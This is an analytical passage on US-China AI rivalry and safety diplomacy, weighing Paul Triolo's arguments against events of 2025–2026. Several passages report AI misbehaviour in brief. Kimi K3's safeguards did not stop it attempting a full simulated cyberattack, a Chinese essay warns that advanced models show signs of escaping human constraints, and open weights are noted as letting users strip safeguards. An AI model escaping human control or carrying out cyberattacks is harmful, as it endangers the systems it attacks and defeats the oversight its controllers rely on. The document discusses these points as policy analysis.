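Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones, but not always. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more than Opus on long office tasks and took nearly an hour per task. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive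 if it needs many words to finish a task.

Triolo's argument works well against officials who define winning as market share, but it does little against Aschenbrenner or Amodei, who care about the most powerful model because they think it could help build the next one. Criminals can also use a model that is only "good enough". In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, but Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

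### Whether China wants AGI

Triolo says China is clearly not "AGI-pilled", meaning it is not organising itself around the belief that AGI is near and will change everything. He said this in a comment on "The Bitter Lessons", an essay by Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025. Triolo added that he had spent a lot of time in China "looking for such a pill".

This is wrong as a description of the companies. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim, and in September he described a path to superintelligence. Chief executives have a reason to talk this way to investors and recruits, but the heads of American labs have the same reason, and people in Washington believe them.

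Triolo's argument is stronger on the state's aims. As Lovely pointed out, the 2017 plan set ordinary industrial goals. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI+" guidelines that set targets for adoption, including a usage rate above 90% for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Both are plans for spreading a useful technology. The main exception is an April 2023 Politburo meeting that called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, which can mean either "general" or "general-purpose" AI. Even if the Politburo meant "general", one phrase falls far short of a national programme.

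The state's most direct involvement is in hardware. Triolo thinks the government probably pressed SMIC to put Huawei's orders first. The government has also been deciding which companies may buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This affects what the labs can build, whatever the government thinks about AGI. A government that wants self-sufficiency in chips and companies that want AGI can end up supporting the same data centres.

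Gwern's reply in Obsolete gives another reason to doubt that China was racing. Gwern relays the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist who met officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race. Hsu said people there had a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans built something important, China could catch up within a few years and make more money from it. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars training one model without clear support from the top. Gwern gives this account extra weight because Hsu had long talked up Chinese science and would have been expected to report the opposite.

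The account is second-hand and predates R1. A country that plans to follow quickly will start racing when it sees something worth following. Gwern expected Xi to see an American AGI, realise his mistake and declare a national emergency. China's lack of interest in 2024 was a reason for America not to start a race, but it didn't guarantee what China would do later.

By November 2026, attitudes near the top may have been changing. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear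 in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay presents an intelligence explosion as a danger, so it isn't evidence of a plan to cause one. But it makes Triolo's phrase look dated. Anyone who believes AI could improve itself that fast has accepted one of the main premises of the race, and could conclude either that both countries should slow down or that China must not be second. Triolo's argument depends on Beijing concluding that both should slow down.

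Ball agrees with Triolo that China is not fixated on AGI, but he does not think this removes the conflict. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes an "unbounded, multi-dimensional" competition in technology, science and the economy. He thinks each country has settled on the strategy that suits it. America sells advanced AI as software that runs on its chips and cloud services, while China builds AI into robots and other machines, where its strength in manufacturing is an advantage. He calls the two strategies complementary.

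Triolo welcomed the first point but objected to the "structural conflict" he saw in the rest. He replied that if the rivalry rests on doubtful assumptions about where AI is heading, the two countries should have more room to work together. This is a fair reply to people who want to race to AGI, but it misses much of Ball's case. The US and China can compete bitterly over factories, chips and influence without either expecting AGI, as they did before ChatGPT. But Ball's version of the conflict, like a contest for market share, has no finish line, so it is much less dangerous than the one Triolo fears.

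### Who decided to publish the models

Triolo says the idea of releasing open-weight models came from the Chinese labs, though American officials sometimes treat it as a state strategy to undercut American companies. DeepSeek led, most of the other labs followed, and bureaucrats in Beijing were as surprised by DeepSeek's success as people in Silicon Valley were. He thinks publishing the models helped the labs make up for their shortage of compute, and that some Chinese safety researchers also favoured it.

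The companies' behaviour fits this account. Alibaba was publishing models in 2023, well before DeepSeek became famous, and it still decides case by case whether to release a model's weights. In 2025 it released the weights of several Qwen models but offered its largest, the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. A state campaign to spread free models worldwide would presumably have included Qwen3-Max.

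The labs began the practice, but they may not be the ones to decide when it ends. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese models. Triolo thought the discussions were preliminary and the government was undecided, but he expected it to act eventually.

### Links to the military

Triolo claims that all the leading developers are civilian, with "little or no links" to the military. In January 2025, however, the US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis, and Washington did not publish its evidence. If the accusation is true, Triolo's claim is wrong about a company he himself ranks among the world's top four labs.

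Reuters reported in 2025 that a senior American official had accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, again without public proof. Reuters also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had shown off a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. The vehicle shows that the arms industry wants the technology, but Norinco could have used the model without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download it.

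Triolo argues that no Chinese military organisation would send sensitive data to a foreign data centre, so there was little military reason to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. He is probably right about the data, but this is less reassuring than he intends. A civilian lab with no link to the military could train a general model on rented chips in Japan and publish it, and the army could then run it in China on its own data.

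## Safety talks between the United States and China

Triolo argues that the race keeps the two countries from agreeing on how to make AI safe. Events in 2025 mostly supported his argument. But in 2026 the two governments began to talk, while American officials still described AI as a race.

### How a race could crowd out safety

Triolo gives his fullest account of this in The Cairo Review. He argues that governments that expect the first country with AGI to dominate will not discuss slowing down, because they could lose the race. Their distrust also keeps them from agreeing on tests for dangerous models or limits on their release, so criminals and terrorists can choose whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. Triolo wrote in mid-2025 that American policy had blocked progress towards international safety rules and would "continue to preclude" it.

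Triolo cites Amodei's 2017 warning about a US-China race as evidence. Amodei later came to favour an American-led coalition that would stay ahead of China, and Triolo replies that the dangers Amodei named had become much more pressing by 2025. The warning shows that a leading advocate of the race once saw the problem as Triolo does, but not that Amodei was wrong to change course. Amodei could say that the race had become unavoidable and that what mattered by then was who led it.

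The argument also depends on the assumption that neither country will do enough without an agreement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has instead proposed "parallel" action, in which each government tests and restricts its own models for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. Anthropic did something similar when it withheld Mythos in April 2026, during the race, though no treaty required it. But its decision did not bind anyone else, and holding back is a greater disadvantage when a rival is close behind.

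### From Bletchley to Shanghai

The British government began the main international effort on AI safety in 2023 with a summit at Bletchley Park. Triolo credits the process that followed with creating a network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes worked with leading labs on ways to test whether a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out advanced cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the network did not include China when it formally launched in November 2024.

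The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May, but achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. If that is right, the chip dispute did leave less room to discuss safety at Geneva, and this is the most direct evidence for the mechanism Triolo describes. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

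In February 2025 Triolo attended a closed meeting at the Paris AI Action Summit where China introduced its counterpart to the Western safety institutes, now called the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of universities and research centres with no authority over companies. Triolo also spoke on a panel about how AI developers could keep working together on safety if governments did not. He thought the summit had sidelined the safety community.

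A meeting in Singapore led to the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, a paper on priorities for safety research. Triolo valued the meeting because OpenAI, Anthropic and the think tank RAND, all supporters of compute governance, met Chinese academics and safety researchers there. But no leading Chinese AI company attended, and he found the Chinese government's position unclear. He says American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend such conferences, but gives no example of a company that wanted to attend the Singapore meeting and could not.

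Meanwhile, China was building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi launched it in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a year after his premier had proposed it. The Sinica Podcast noted that Xi credited the United States as the birthplace of AI, offered developing countries 5,000 training places, and called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The G7 countries had recently discussed a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. Triolo's theory predicts rival groups like these, although China would probably want influence in the developing world even without a race.

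### Mythos and the return to talks

Jake Sullivan says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China, but that it had a "far more laissez-faire" view and showed little interest. The article reports that the administration changed its mind because Mythos alarmed both governments, and that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

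MacCarthy and Schonander also call the announcement of Mythos on 7 April the turning point. Each government could see that criminals with a model so good at finding software flaws would threaten its own banks and power grids.

After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on "best practices" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Triolo and Graylin had identified almost exactly the same shared interest in January 2025. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue on 19 May. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader agenda, including a "race to the top" on safety, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

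Mythos prompted the two governments to talk, but it also made the talks harder by giving China new reason to think that the United States would keep the best defensive tools for itself and its friends. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to repair their systems, but none was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable until the government relented. Triolo called Chinese access to Mythos "politically radioactive" in Washington, and he and Sacks discussed on the Sinica Podcast why the issue topped China's list of grievances.

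### What the governments agreed

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first AI dialogue under Trump took place shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each country would have to tell the other.

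Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is vague enough to include an officer who spends a few seconds approving a machine's list of targets.

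Triolo said in July that he wanted the dialogue to produce a "crisis management mechanism" through which the two governments would define red lines on cyber operations, biological threats, military escalation, the theft of models and misuse by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, thought this too ambitious and preferred regular exchanges between technical experts. The September agreement created a means of managing a crisis, which was the easier part of what Triolo wanted, but announced no red lines.

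### Triolo's recommendations

In the 2025 essay Triolo made five proposals:

- a channel for the two governments to discuss AI, and AGI in particular, along with gestures of trust such as looser controls on the chips that run finished models;
- a revived Bletchley process, with Britain as mediator, to test models and agree on how to judge how close they are to AGI;
- open weights across the whole industry as the eventual goal;
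- membership for Chinese companies in the Frontier Model Forum, a group through which leading AI developers work together on safety;
- a public education campaign to widen the debate beyond a few labs and government departments.

The governments have since created the channel, but without the gestures of trust. Chinese membership of the Forum looks much harder to arrange, because the US government has blacklisted some organisations that would naturally take part in safety work, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

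In mid-2026 Triolo co-wrote a more practical guide, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Its main idea is that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who understand advanced models are not the people with power. For longer-term questions such as runaway AI, the roadmap recommends Graylin's paper "Beyond Rivalry".

On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but it cannot stop a release. The White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff. In China, the foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the security, industrial and military bodies that would have to carry out an agreement.

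Under the roadmap, talks would therefore last one or two years and would not end in a single treaty. The roadmap suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, because neither country wants those capabilities to spread. It also suggests starting with cybersecurity, which is more awkward because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and companies.

The paper still describes mistrust and competition as fundamental, but it also argues that disorganised bureaucracies can defeat an agreement that both leaders want. This weakens the claim that race thinking is what blocks safety cooperation. Even if both governments stopped racing, they would still have to decide who is allowed to test a model and who can act on the result.

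### Whether the race crowded out the talks

Triolo's 2025 prediction that American policy would continue to prevent progress was too strong. Trump was still talking about beating China when he agreed to the dialogue, and Bessent announced it while insisting that America was far ahead.

The timing of the talks also did not follow changes in the export controls. The Biden administration both imposed the controls and held the Geneva meeting, and Sullivan, who championed choke points, asked his successors to keep talking. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips but at first ignored the dialogue. The race may partly explain its lack of interest, since a government that wants to win will be reluctant to slow its companies down. But Sullivan describes the administration as disliking regulation, which would have had much the same effect without a Chinese rival.

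Older agreements suggest that rivals can discuss safety for years without becoming friends. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modeling an AI dialogue on the two militaries' long-running talks about avoiding accidents at sea. They say such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides benefit. Hawks can also find a reason to take part. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

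However, avoiding a collision weakens neither navy, whereas a limit on advanced models could cause the leading country to lose its lead. Triolo's mechanism therefore explains why the two countries have no shared limits more convincingly than it explains why they did not talk. After three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, the two countries have announced a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle about military decisions, none of which requires either country to delay or withhold a model.

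*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) also provides some evidence of the distrust at the start of Triolo's chain. It compares how American officials and Chinese state media wrote about DeepSeek. American officials took DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips as proof that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took its success as proof that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Each government saw the same event as a reason to carry on as before. The study shows how race claims can confirm themselves, but not whether they kept officials from negotiating.

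It took fear of an AI model to bring the two governments together for talks, which fits poorly with Triolo's complaint in January 2025 that safety experts were scaring the public.

### Chinese reluctance and the problem of checking

Beijing has its own reasons to resist limits. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that China may see proposed deals as a covert way to contain it, and that it dislikes the openness that arms control needs. The article draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity before it will negotiate. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, writes that Chinese officials worry about AI, but they think the self-improving systems that frighten Americans are an American problem, and that America is free to slow down by itself.

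Triolo can reply that Chinese suspicion is partly a response to years of American controls. That is plausible, but China was secretive about its nuclear forces long before the AI race, so a friendlier American policy would probably not remove all of its reluctance. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warned about an intelligence explosion, may be a better sign that Beijing is starting to see the risk as its own problem.

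Any real limit would also require a way to check compliance. Triolo points out that the United States has negotiated with China before on nuclear testing and proliferation. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, adds that Washington and Moscow worked together during the Cold War on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. AI models are harder to monitor than missile silos, which are visible from space, because a lab can copy a model to another building without leaving any outward sign. Large data centres are easier to find, but an inspector who finds one still wouldn't know what is being trained there.

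To judge a model properly, inspectors have to be able to use it. The Asia Society roadmap notes that Chinese researchers make this point and that American officials can easily interpret it as a request for American technology. The executive order of June 2026 also makes talks harder. The test for deciding when a model is dangerous enough for government review is classified under the order, so American negotiators could not tell China what their threshold is without revealing a secret. MacCarthy suggests beginning with an exchange of methods for testing models, which would reveal much less than access to the models themselves.

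*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns against binding commitments because China might not keep its side. It points out that the Cold War hotline was useful for communicating in a crisis, not for producing treaties.

### The lead as bargaining power

Supporters of the race counter Triolo by arguing that China is talking at all because America is ahead. Bessent said in May that he doubted the talks would look the same if China had the lead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants to pair safety talks with tighter controls. He argues that a larger lead would let the United States design the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic argued in a policy memo, also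 in May, that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will fear falling behind if they regulate.

Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained why deeper cooperation on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial". He wrote that a strategy portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks harder.

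The timing of the talks supports Bessent, because they followed an American model that China could not match and had reason to fear. The Shenzhen summit also counts against Triolo's reply, at least so far. Washington tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and the two leaders still reached their understanding on military decisions. But an American lead may bring China into talks without getting it to accept limits. If ChinaTalk's comparison with nuclear weapons is right, China will put off serious concessions until it has caught up, and a bigger American lead would delay them further.

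Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would offer to loosen the chip controls in return for a safety pact. Triolo's idea of easing some controls to build trust is a milder version. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any such trade, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, who want to keep chips out of the safety talks. A trade has the advantage of giving China something it wants, but it would immediately give Chinese labs more compute in return for promises that the United States cannot yet check.

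### Open weights and non-state actors

Triolo's support for open weights conflicts with his fear of criminals and terrorists, because anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem.

Bessent wants the talks to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, but no agreement between governments can do that once a company has published a model's weights. Chinese labs are the most likely to publish them, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3. If Washington asked Beijing to stop these releases, Beijing would probably suspect an attempt to hold back its most successful AI exports. The American position is also inconsistent, since the Trump administration's own AI strategy encourages open models for their "geostrategic value".

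Restricting only American models does not solve the problem. The Asia Society roadmap suggests that the order against Fable may have pushed foreign companies and governments towards Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off. Open models also help defenders, especially those that American companies deny access to their models. A Chinese hospital that cannot use Mythos could search its software for flaws with a downloaded model.

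Triolo wants open weights so that neither government has to guess at the other's progress, but published weights don't reveal what a lab is keeping back. A company that believed it was close to AGI would have strong reason to keep its best model secret, and that is the one its rivals would fear. Openness would reassure them only if someone could make sure that every lab published everything, which would require the same inspections that the two governments have not yet agreed to.

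By July 2026 Triolo was more cautious. He told Differentiated Understanding that it was not surprising for Beijing to consider controls on open models approaching the frontier, given what they could now do in cybersecurity and biology. The international body he described that month offers a possible solution. Its inspectors could privately examine the most dangerous models and report their findings to both governments, while companies kept publishing weaker ones. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors with their labs' most valuable secrets.
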